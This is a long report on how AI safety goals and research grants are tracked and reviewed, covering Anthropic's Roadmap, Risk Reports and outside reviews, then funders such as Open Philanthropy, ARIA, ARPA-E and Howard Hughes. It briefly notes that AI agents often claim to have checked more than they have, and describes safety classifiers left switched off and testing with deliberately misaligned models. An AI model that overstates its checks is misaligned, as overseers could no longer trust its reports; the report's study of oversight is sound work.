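The update is less informative about the project's main questions. Anthropic wrote that it had run work in the prototypes to test how much they would reduce productivity, but didn't publish a figure. It also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, but didn't explain whether it had resolved its earlier doubts.

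Anthropic records even small corrections in the log. From May to July, the page gave the project's deadline as September 15 instead of September 30, and Anthropic logged the typo when it fixed it.

### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public description of the character and principles it wants Claude to have. The alignment goal, due on October 1, was to check more systematically that Claude's training and behaviour matched the constitution.

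| Part of the goal | Stated confidence in February | Result in October |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Moderate | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against it | Moderate | Done, then dropped as a routine check |
| Assess each major model's behaviour | High | Done for all assessed models |
| Use interpretability in those assessments | Moderate | Done in all recent reports on new models |
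| Test the case for Claude's safety thoroughly, for example with deliberately misaligned models | High | Done less extensively than intended |

The clearest shortfall was in the last row. Anthropic had high confidence that it could do this testing, but it acknowledged in February that the testing was not yet thorough. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, since "thoroughly" has no fixed meaning and it could probably have called the work finished.

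Anthropic stopped running the data check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later run on another sample found nothing at all. The update doesn't give the numbers needed to tell whether the check was redundant. If the check found 20 problems and the existing reviews had caught all 20, those reviews probably miss fewer than about 14% of such problems. (If they missed 14%, they would catch all 20 only about 5% of the time.) This assumes that the two methods don't share blind spots. If the check found nothing in the first place, it may have been bad at finding problems. Anthropic could test this by planting bad examples in the data and counting how many the check flags.

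The July change to this goal loosened its deadline. Anthropic had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of changing it internally. The deadline is now 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new version. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. If it revised the Constitution on January 1 and first deployed a model trained on it on June 1, the old wording would require publication by April 1, while the new wording would allow it to wait until August 30. Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish a draft it hasn't used.

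Anthropic says it is retiring the goal "in its current form" while it thinks about which goals work best for alignment. It will keep updating the public Constitution, and it still promises in its policy to conduct systematic alignment assessments once its models can automate research. But it has set no date for a new goal, which leaves the alignment part of the Roadmap without a dated goal only months before the period Anthropic was preparing for.

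### Whether goals that can change still work

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of the policy, helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a public goal works as a "forcing function". Much safety work needs help from busy people in different departments, who may not agree that it is important. Making Claude harder to jailbreak, for example, required some people to build classifiers into the production systems and keep them cheap to run, and others to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic wouldn't have done this as well without something like its policy. Everyone knew that leadership had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who got in its way could expect objections.

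He also thinks the old policy's later requirements did harm because Anthropic couldn't meet them. The policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers once models became capable enough, which might have happened within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without a pause or something similar. People could try long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon, but neither felt as urgent as the earlier work.

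The old rules would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause if it concluded that a model had crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models hadn't crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

He instead favors goals that are ambitious but achievable, and compares this to how a runner runs faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. This fits Locke and Latham's finding that harder goals improve performance only while people can reach them. When drafting the Roadmap, Anthropic asked the people needed for each goal whether they thought it was doable, and looked for situations in which the company would regret committing to it.

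Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to provide enough pressure without the threat of a pause, though he admits he can't be confident of this. Performance reviews also again tempt people to choose easy goals, which is why many users of OKRs don't base pay on OKR grades.

The Roadmap's record doesn't show whether public dates help. The red-teaming team might have finished just as early without a public date. In May, Anthropic decided against setting a new goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

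Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doesn't think goals like these can replace commitments. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, and when the policy requires a strong argument that a model is safe, Anthropic decides what counts as strong. He thinks the old rules were meant to make the company keep its promises even when this became expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. He also thinks that even if Anthropic met all the goals, it wouldn't be ready for AI that rapidly improves itself.

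The retired alignment goal supports his objection. Anthropic wrote the goal, judged its own progress and withdrew the goal, all without needing anyone outside the company to agree. The policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published its updates without asking whether the company was right to drop the data check.

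Mowshowitz also worried that without the old commitment, Anthropic wouldn't consider a pause. In November 2026 it did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This was narrower than pausing development, but probably more costly than anything on the Roadmap. No published goal or rule required it. Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as its current policy on December 2.

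Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, take a position between the two. Writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, they say their first reaction was rather negative but became more positive as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also think the Roadmap makes progress easier to judge than the old policy did, because Anthropic had never properly defined the safeguards it promised for more advanced models.

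But they share the concern that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" and suggest that it commit to minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals. Such a commitment would have helped with the isolated environment. Anthropic could still have moved people to more urgent work, but readers would have known how many it moved.

### What the first Risk Report missed

Dated goals only help with problems somebody has thought of. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) corrected the company's first, published in February, which had left out a whole area.

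Anthropic hires contractors through outside companies to talk to its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons weren't running on the platforms the contractors used. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the logs could have noticed.

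The gap was nine months old when Anthropic published the February report. In August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. The public learned about the gap 15 months after it opened.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, though this conclusion depends largely on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic also concluded that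 there were now more likely to be other, similar problems it didn't know about.

The red-teaming goal couldn't have revealed this gap because it measures how well the classifiers resist attack when they are running. A team could win all 24 comparisons without learning that nobody had turned the classifiers on for 50,000 people. A simpler goal might have revealed it, such as listing every route people use to reach a model and sending a test request through each one every month.

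Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he says Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that companies report more honestly when bad news doesn't automatically trigger a severe penalty, but one candid report can't show that the policy change caused the candour.

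### Checks by other people

METR, an outside organization, reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research, with access to some confidential material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This criticism was useful, but METR wasn't reviewing the part about biological weapons. Even a reviewer of that part might have missed the failure to mention the contractors, because an omission is much harder to notice than a weak argument.

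In August, Anthropic also published a review of its report's section on misaligned AI, written by Claude Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes and called one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. The model noted a conflict of interest, since the report was about Claude models. AI agents also often claim to have checked more than they have. Still, a reviewer that can search the company's messages may find things that a reader of the finished report can't.

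In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Unlike METR's reviewers in the spring, the six staff can look for things that Anthropic left out. Six people can't check everything, so they may find more by testing whether a few safeguards are running than by reading the next report closely.

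Since April, the Trust has had the power to order an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not done so by August, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of what the company says will be annual accounts of how well it is serving its public mission. Anthropic assesses itself under five broad headings, including whether "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the Trust adds a two-page commentary at the end.

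An annual report on aims this broad is unlikely to reveal that a particular project has stalled. But the Trust could write a similar comment, perhaps a paragraph long, whenever Anthropic closes or retires a Roadmap goal. The trustees already receive the full Roadmap, and their comments would give the public a second opinion on each result. They would need to speak to the people who did the work, since otherwise they would mostly be relying on what the company's leaders had told them.

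## Grant forecasts and reports to AI safety funders

Anthropic rates its confidence in its safety goals as "high" or "moderate". Staff at Open Philanthropy, an AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, use percentages instead. When they recommend a grant, they can include forecasts of what the grantee will achieve and by when, and they later mark each forecast true or false.

### How Open Philanthropy scored its forecasts

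Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But they can be well calibrated without being able to tell a promising grant from a weak one. If grantees reach half of their milestones, someone who gives every milestone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score also reflects that second ability. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where an outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose a grantmaker gives a safety group an 80% chance of hiring two researchers by June and a 30% chance of publishing a benchmark by December. The group hires the researchers but doesn't publish. The squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. Forecasting 50% both times would have scored 0.25. But if the group had also published the benchmark,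 the second squared difference would have been 0.49 and the grantmaker would have scored 0.265, slightly worse than forecasting 50% both times.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

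Staff were fairly well calibrated except when they were more than 90% confident. Only slightly more than half of the forecasts they made with that much confidence came true. There were just eight, but bad luck probably doesn't explain the result. If each had a 91% chance of coming true, five or fewer would have done so only about 3% of the time.

Staff were weak at telling successes from failures. A Brier score equals the unpredictability of the outcomes (0.25 when half of them happen), plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus "resolution", which measures how well the forecasts separate what will happen from what won't. Prieto gives the resolution as 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which means the calibration penalty was only about 0.004. Staff would get the same resolution by sorting outcomes into two equal groups, with 69% happening in one and 31% in the other. Most of the forecasts took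 seconds or minutes to make, and Prieto isn't sure that better ones would be worth the extra time.

The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt when the result was ambiguous. Staff also hadn't scored 602 of the forecasts that were due, often because they were waiting for the grant to come up for renewal, so the 743 scored forecasts may not be typical. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, similarly had results for only 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. A funder could check for both problems with little work by picking 50 overdue forecasts at random and asking a colleague to score them.

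Many of Prieto's example forecasts are about hiring, new offices or whether the funder will want to renew the grant, and a funder can learn little about the research from them. A more useful one gives a 75% chance that a trusted expert will consider the grantee's work "very good" after two years. A team can change direction and still pass this test, but the funder has to find an expert who will read the work.

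A grantee can also succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the grant. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* tries to isolate the grant's effect for 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money in July 2026, with forecasts for each proposal at three levels of donation, including zero. If a group has a 60% chance of finishing a project without the donation and 70% with it, the donation adds ten percentage points. Nobody can score that difference directly, because each project receives only one amount.

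Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make forecasts about their grants. In March 2026 it closed a separate fund that supported other people's forecasting work. It doesn't seem to have published scores for its own forecasts since 2022, so outsiders can't tell whether its staff have become less overconfident.

### What became of 23 grants

Without forecasts, a reviewer has to guess what a funder expected, as Sempere (2021) did in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* for 23 grants from a fund that supports AI safety work, among other things. Every grantee had had at least two years to produce results. Sempere searched briefly for each one on Google and on two forums popular in the field, mostly without contacting anybody, and judged whether the results met expectations.

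| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The six grants in the last row received 36% of the money, more than those in any other row. Depending on how those six went, between 48% and 74% of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. Sempere puts the success rate lower, at 30 to 40%, perhaps because a risky grant can meet expectations without succeeding. That rate might be acceptable for a fund that looks for a few big successes.

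When Sempere followed up on some of the grants with no results online, the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Grantees were also sending reviews to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity linked to the fund, and Sempere suggested using them to make such evaluations routine. Some of the missing information may therefore have been in reviews that nobody had collated.

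Robert Miles received a $39,000 grant to make videos about AI alignment. His average audience rose from about 20,000 views to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere couldn't find out whether the videos led people to do or support safety research, which is presumably what the fund cares about most.

Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done similar work tended to do better. But a fund that favored such applicants would mostly support people who could afford to start without pay.

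Sempere showed the assessments of individual grants to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful. Sempere published only two, worried that a mistaken or harsh verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. This is a good reason to keep individual verdicts private, but a fund could still publish totals like those in the table every year. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a similar review.

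### What funders ask for now

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, most of its grantees don't have to write formal reports, though the law sometimes requires them, for example for grants to individuals and companies. The UK government sets much stricter terms for the Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme, in a model agreement from DSIT, the department that funds AISI. Other backers of the project may use different terms.

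| | Coefficient Giving | Alignment Project (DSIT grants) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reports | None by default | Monthly, against agreed measures |
| Progress checks | Commonly every six months, by phone or form | Monthly review |
| Payment | Usually before the checks begin | Monthly, after the work |
| At the end | New investigation if the grantee seeks renewal | Final report on results |

Coefficient Giving's check-ins cover progress, difficulties and any questions left open when it approved the grant. The funder looks most closely at a project at renewal, when a typical investigation takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time, probably far more than a year of check-ins. But a project that stalls soon after a check-in could continue for almost six months before the funder asks about it again.

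After a review, DSIT can raise or cut the grant, change the measures of success, or ask for a plan to put things right. If it decides progress is unsatisfactory, it can stop paying and demand back some or all of what it has paid. The grantee normally gets a chance to fix the problem first.

These powers could make reports less honest. Managers of the state software projects hid problems from a board that could stop their funding, and this department can also take money back. The department treats materially misleading information as a breach, but a report can omit a failed test without containing a false statement.

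Grantees also can't change the funded work on their own. This keeps projects from drifting, but a team that discovers in month two that its method can't work has to ask permission to try another. The agreement leaves the milestones blank for each project to fill in, so a team can reduce this problem by writing them as learning goals, which it can meet even if the method fails.

Payment in arrears is hard on small groups. A grantee has to spend the money first, claim it by the tenth working day of the next month, and then wait up to 30 days for payment after the department approves the claim. Money spent on March 1 might not come back until the middle of May. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

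The Long-Term Future Fund has given its grantees much more privacy. EA Funds, which runs the fund, says in *May 2021* (2021) that it shows grantees its public grant reports before publishing them. An older call for applications, *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*, offered anonymous grants with no public reporting. This probably attracts people who would not otherwise apply, but it makes outside reviews like Sempere's harder.

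### ARIA's change of course

A funder's plan can also stop making sense while its grantees are meeting their milestones. This happened to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. The programme was to use powerful AI to build narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. One group of teams would build the mathematical tools, a new nonprofit would develop the machine learning, and other teams would apply the results to areas such as energy networks.

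ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published in June, offered the nonprofit a single award of £18 million. Applications were to be 30 to 50 pages long and were due on October 1. ARIA had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing them.

It dropped the award close to that deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought companies would soon develop many of the capabilities the nonprofit was supposed to provide. In a conversation with a colleague and ARIA's chief technology officer, he mentioned that they would probably choose none of the applicants. The technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the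 chief executive.

So the decision came out of a conversation rather than a scheduled review. ARIA did well to stop before spending the £18 million, especially since it had already paid teams to write proposals, and that commitment could easily have led it to go ahead with the award. But it could probably have acted sooner. Dalrymple said in November that every leading model of the past 12 months had exceeded his expectations, so he had seen several months of this evidence before the call went out in June.

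ARIA rightly required applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and to predict how general AI progress would change this over two years. If ARIA had done this itself in June and set a level of progress at which it would cancel the award, it might have spared applicants a summer of work.

In 2026 ARIA reviewed the rest of the programme. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, it then cancelled a second round of funding for applications in areas such as energy and shifted its focus to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. It said that AI progress had falsified its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. The new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the £18 million has moved to the mathematical tools, and that the direction also changed because countries have become less likely to agree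 soon on requiring such safety guarantees.

New projects will get more frequent chances to change course. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for secure software, divides the work into eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify a component for six weeks, and then an independent team spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the teams study the results and agree on the next target with ARIA. The cancelled award would have required light quarterly reports and a set of technical milestones. Under the new system, ARIA also gets test results that don't come from the grantee. Its staff could still approve targets that are too easy, and a week may be too short to find the worst flaws.

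### Whether the reports are worth it

One simple test of a public report is whether it states earlier goals and identifies the ones that were missed. Ammann's plan does the first part well, opening with the original aim and explaining which assumptions failed. But the 2025 call also had dated milestones, including a full specification of the programme's mathematical language by September 2026, and ARIA's main page for the programme doesn't mention whether the teams delivered it. Prieto's report counts 361 forecasts that didn't come true but doesn't identify the grants, so a donor can judge the funder's accuracy but not the progress of any project. Anthropic's list of previous goals passes the test more fully than either.

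How often a funder should ask for reports depends on the size of the grant. Suppose each report costs £500 in writing and reading time, so monthly reports cost £5,000 a year more than half-yearly ones. If a project stalls at a random moment, the next monthly report is half a month away on average, and the next half-yearly one is three months away. On a one-year grant of £300,000, the extra two and a half months cost £62,500. Monthly reports then pay for themselves if they lead someone to stop or redirect at least 8% of projects. On a £50,000 grant, the smallest the Alignment Project normally offers, that threshold rises to 48%. AISI says it adjusts reporting to the value and length of each project, which makes sense given these numbers.

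The calculation counts only reports that somebody acts on. While writing a report, a team may notice that its work has stalled, but a funder that never changes a grant partway through gains little from reading twelve reports a year. It would probably learn more from two a year if its staff compared each one with the forecasts they made when they approved the grant.

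## Close review at ARPA-E and long grants at Howard Hughes

Oversight by AI safety funders ranges from monthly reviews to a phone call every six months, and it is too early to tell which works better. Two American funders in other fields differ even more in how closely they oversee research, and economists have studied both. ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, reviews every project each quarter and often rewrites the project's milestones. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit that supports biologists, mostly leaves its scientists alone for about five years.

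### Quarterly reviews at ARPA-E

ARPA-E funds work on technologies such as electricity storage and inexpensive transistors. Its awards average $2.3 million, and most projects last two or three years. Before work starts, each team agrees on milestones with a program director, a scientist or engineer who typically serves for three years and may oversee about 20 projects.

Each quarter the team sends the director a status report and meets with them to discuss it. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency's staff try to find out what the team has learned, not just whether it met its milestones. If a missed milestone was too ambitious, the director may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If the team met its milestones easily, the director may make later ones harder. Teams that expect this have a reason to meet each target only narrowly.

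At least 45% of projects gained or lost a milestone. The share with any milestone change was probably higher, because ARPA-E's database records new and deleted milestones but often misses changes to a target or date. ARPA-E also didn't systematically record why milestones changed, so readers of the database can't tell whether a team changed a milestone because it had learned something or because it had fallen behind. Managers of the state software projects hid delays by changing milestones when they fell behind. Anthropic avoids this problem with little writing in its log of changes to its safety goals.

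Close review can also let a funder take bigger risks at the start. Suppose a three-year project costs $1 million a year and has a 20% chance of producing something worth $12 million. The expected benefit is $2.4 million, so the funder shouldn't commit $3 million to it. But if the funder can tell after the first year whether the project will work, it can spend $1 million and continue only in the 20% of cases where it will. The expected cost drops to $1.4 million, so the project is worth funding.

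ARPA-E seems to take such risks. If it had funded only the applications with the highest reviewer scores, 49% of its projects would not have been funded. Among applications with the same average score, it was more likely to fund those on which reviewers disagreed.

### What the ratings revealed

Program directors rate each project green, yellow or red every quarter. The table shows how common each rating was and what followed it.

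| Rating | Meaning | Share of all ratings | Green next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Red next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | On track | 55% | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Yellow | Missed milestones but can recover | 38% | 21% | 71% | 8% |
| Red | Missed a critical milestone and may not recover | 7% | 5% | 29% | 66% |

These figures suggest that roughly 85% of newly red projects had been yellow the quarter before. (Yellow projects that turned red make up about 0.38 × 0.08 = 3% of ratings, and green projects that turned red about 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.6%.) ARPA-E therefore usually had at least three months' warning of serious trouble, which executives overseeing software projects often don't get. However, directors choose the ratings themselves, and some may have been reluctant to move a project straight from green to red.

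A red rating often didn't end a project. About a third of red projects improved the next quarter, and some stayed red for several quarters and still ran to full term. ARPA-E has no rule that ends a project after, for example, two red quarters in a row. The National Academies point out that such a rule could end a project because its lead researcher had been ill.

Directors could also use this freedom to protect projects they had chosen themselves. ARPA-E's directors serve short terms, and 70% of projects changed director at least once, which allows a rough test. If directors were protecting their own choices, the projects that changed director should have been more likely to end early or finish red. The National Academies found no such link. This is reassuring, but ARPA-E ended so few projects early that a moderate difference would be hard to detect.

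The assessment counts 25 early terminations among 440 completed projects, or about 6%. Elsewhere it puts the number of completed projects at 234, which would make the rate 11%. Either way, directors rewrote milestones much more often than they recommended ending a project. All but three of the projects that ended early were red at the time.

Changes to budgets and schedules mostly gave teams more money and time, with an average gain of $0.2 million and half a year per project. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used ARPA-E's internal data and found that staff changed projects frequently, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. These results suggest that struggling projects often got extra time. That could be a good use of money if a team had a promising result and needed six months to confirm it. It could also be escalation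 of commitment, and the averages don't show which was more common.

### How ARPA-E's projects turned out

The most direct evidence on ARPA-E's judgement comes from the projects it cut. Goldstein and Kearney found that these projects, which lost funding or time, were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than others that ended up about the same size. They conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive.

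This could be because directors are good at spotting weak projects, or because cutting a project lowers its output. A team that planned to spend two years building equipment and a third year using it will have little to publish if it loses the third year, while a team that knew from the start it had two years would have planned differently. To separate the two explanations, ARPA-E would have to spare some of the projects it meant to cut, preferably chosen at random, and see how they did.

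Evidence about businesses is mixed too. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports on a study in which start-ups with ARPA-E funding patented at twice the rate of comparison firms but were no more successful as businesses. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored. Goldstein thinks the result still matters because critics assume high-risk projects will do worse than safe ones.

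A newer review by the National Academies strongly endorsed ARPA-E. According to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, the agency has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009. Those projects led to at least 173 companies, which have raised another $15.2 billion from private investors. Some of those companies would probably have existed anyway, and we can't tell from the totals how much the quarterly reviews contributed.

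Failed projects could still be useful to other teams. The 2017 committee recommended that ARPA-E compile lessons from all its projects, including those it terminated, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*.

### Five years at Howard Hughes

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but strongly advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH awarded the grant, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method could work. The reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

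A system that tracked Capecchi's work against his reviewers' preferred plan would have shown him departing from it. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't produced strong data in time.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a comparison between NIH's standard project grant and an appointment at Howard Hughes.

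| | Howard Hughes | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | A scientist, who can change projects | A project with set deliverables |
| Usual term | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| What reviewers see | Five papers and a short proposal | A detailed plan, preliminary results and a long list of achievements |
| Time to review | Six weeks | At least three months |
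| Feedback | Questions from an expert panel, plus annual meetings with other appointees | Comments on the application, of varying quality |
| After a refusal | Two more years of funding to wind down | Funding stops |

Howard Hughes scientists published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, so the five-paper limit keeps reviewers from judging them by how many papers they published. Scientists have to choose the work they consider most important, as Perez's collaborators do when they have more plots than fit into a meeting.

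The first review was also fairly lenient. About 15.5% of scientists lost their appointment at the end of the first term, compared with 28% of those who reached the end of a second. Scientists' performance predicted whether Howard Hughes would renew them at the second review, but not at the first. Scientists told Azoulay and colleagues that the first reviewers mainly wanted to see that they had taken on new and uncertain projects.

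### How the scientists compared

Howard Hughes appoints people who are already very successful, so Azoulay and colleagues compared its scientists with similar ones rather than with average biologists. The comparison scientists had won one of five prestigious early-career prizes but still depended mainly on NIH funding. The study started with 393 prize winners and 73 Howard Hughes scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995.

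They then estimated each person's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from characteristics such as gender, career stage, type of laboratory, previous NIH funding and number of highly cited papers. They dropped four appointees who had no close equivalent among the prize winners, and 45 prize winners with almost no chance of an appointment. Among the remaining 348 prize winners, they gave more weight to those who resembled the appointees more closely. Someone with a 50% chance, for example, counted nine times as much as someone with a 10% chance. Finally, Azoulay and colleagues compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that any lasting difference in ability would cancel out.

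| Papers published | Estimated effect of appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Among the most cited 5% for their year | +55% |
| Among the most cited 1% for their year | +97% |

For the first three years, the two groups did about equally well, and the prize winners may have been slightly ahead. The Howard Hughes scientists moved ahead only after four or five years. An evaluator who compared the groups at year three, when a short NIH grant would come up for renewal, could have concluded that the extra freedom achieved nothing.

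Howard Hughes scientists also changed direction more. The subject keywords on their later papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier ones, and their topics were newer. Their NIH grant applications got worse scores than the prize winners' did. That could mean NIH's reviewers disliked unusual ideas, or that people with other funding put less effort into their applications.

Azoulay and colleagues put particular weight on flops, meaning papers that did worse than any the scientist had published before being appointed. Howard Hughes scientists published 35% more of these, which would be odd if the institute had merely picked rising stars. But their total output rose by 39%, so by these estimates the share of their papers that flopped hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different calculations. Still, the flops look like weaker evidence of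 risk-taking than the change in topics. Counting flops also misses experiments that failed so badly that nobody published them.

### Whether money or selection explains it

Howard Hughes scientists had more money than scientists on NIH grants and didn't publish more papers per dollar, so the extra money could explain much of the gap in output. Its role in the gap in top papers is less clear. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study in which additional NIH funding had little effect on citations, though they warn against applying it to scientists as accomplished as these. Money also doesn't easily explain why the Howard Hughes scientists changed topics more, unless new topics need expensive equipment.

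Selection is harder to rule out. Howard Hughes scientists were doing unusually well in the years just before their appointment, and the judges might have recognised who was about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues reply that similar experts chose the prize winners, whose work was about as novel at the start. They also argue that adventurous scientists couldn't apply directly to Howard Hughes, because universities nominated candidates and had few places. These replies are reasonable, but the judges also read candidates' research plans, which the statistical comparison couldn't include.

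Even if the appointments caused the difference, the study can't show which part of them did. Howard Hughes offered more time, money, freedom and expert feedback all at once. A small funder that copies only the five-year term might get very little of the effect.

### Why early judgement discourages new methods

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) explains mathematically why early judgement might matter. In its model, someone works for two periods and chooses a method for each. The known method always has the same chance of success. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, it then seems more likely to succeed again than the known one.

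Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 0.4 chance of success in the first period, rising to 0.8 if it has already succeeded once. Someone who tries it and fails goes back to the known method. The expected number of successes is then:

- Known method twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00
- New method first: 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

Trying the new method is slightly better overall, but it produces fewer expected successes in the first period, 0.4 against 0.5. In Manso's model, someone should still try it as long as its initial chance of success is at least 0.385, given the other numbers here.

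The gain grows quickly with more time. Over five periods, the known method produces 2.5 successes on average. Starting with the new method produces 0.4 + 4 × 0.62 = 2.88, because each later period has an expected 0.62 successes. The gain also grows when people share what they learn. If one member of a five-person team tries the new method and all five adopt it when it works, the team expects 5.5 successes over two periods, compared with 5 if everyone uses the known method. Only one person takes the early loss, so judging that person's first results against those of the other four would be a mistake.

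How people are paid decides whether they try the new method. Suppose a funder pays $100 per success.

| Paid for | Expected pay, known method | Expected pay, new method first |
|---|---|---|
| First period only | $50 | $40 |
| Both periods | $100 | $102 |
| Second period only | $50 | $62 |

Paying for both periods means people gain only $2 by trying something new, and even a little extra effort would outweigh that. Paying only for the second period raises the gain to $12. People still have a reason to work in the unpaid first period, because that is when they find out whether the new method is any good.

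The threat of losing funding can reverse the choice. If the funder stops after one failure, someone using the known method expects 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 successes, while someone trying the new method expects 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72. A funder who wants new methods may therefore need to promise not to stop too soon, even if they will sometimes regret the promise. But the threat also discourages people from doing nothing, so Manso doesn't conclude that funders should never use it.

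Feedback matters for the same reason. Without it, someone who tries the new method can't tell whether to continue. If they use it in both periods, they can expect only 0.8 successes, compared with 1.00 for the known method. In Manso's model, a funder who can see the results must share them if it wants people to explore, but it shouldn't punish an early failure.

In extreme cases, the best contract even pays for an early failure, because failure is good evidence that somebody tried the new method. With the numbers above, the funder should instead reward two successes in a row, because they are slightly better evidence. They are 1.28 times as likely with the new method as with the known one (0.32 against 0.25), while a first failure is only 1.2 times as likely (0.6 against 0.5).

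Manso also describes how Bank of America set up 25 branches to test new ideas and gave the team running them a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the team's experiments failed. Its leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The target didn't help much while the team still expected the rest of the bank to judge it by its successes.

### The lemonade stand

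In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, a price, a colour and how much lemon and sugar to use, then saw their profit and one customer comment.

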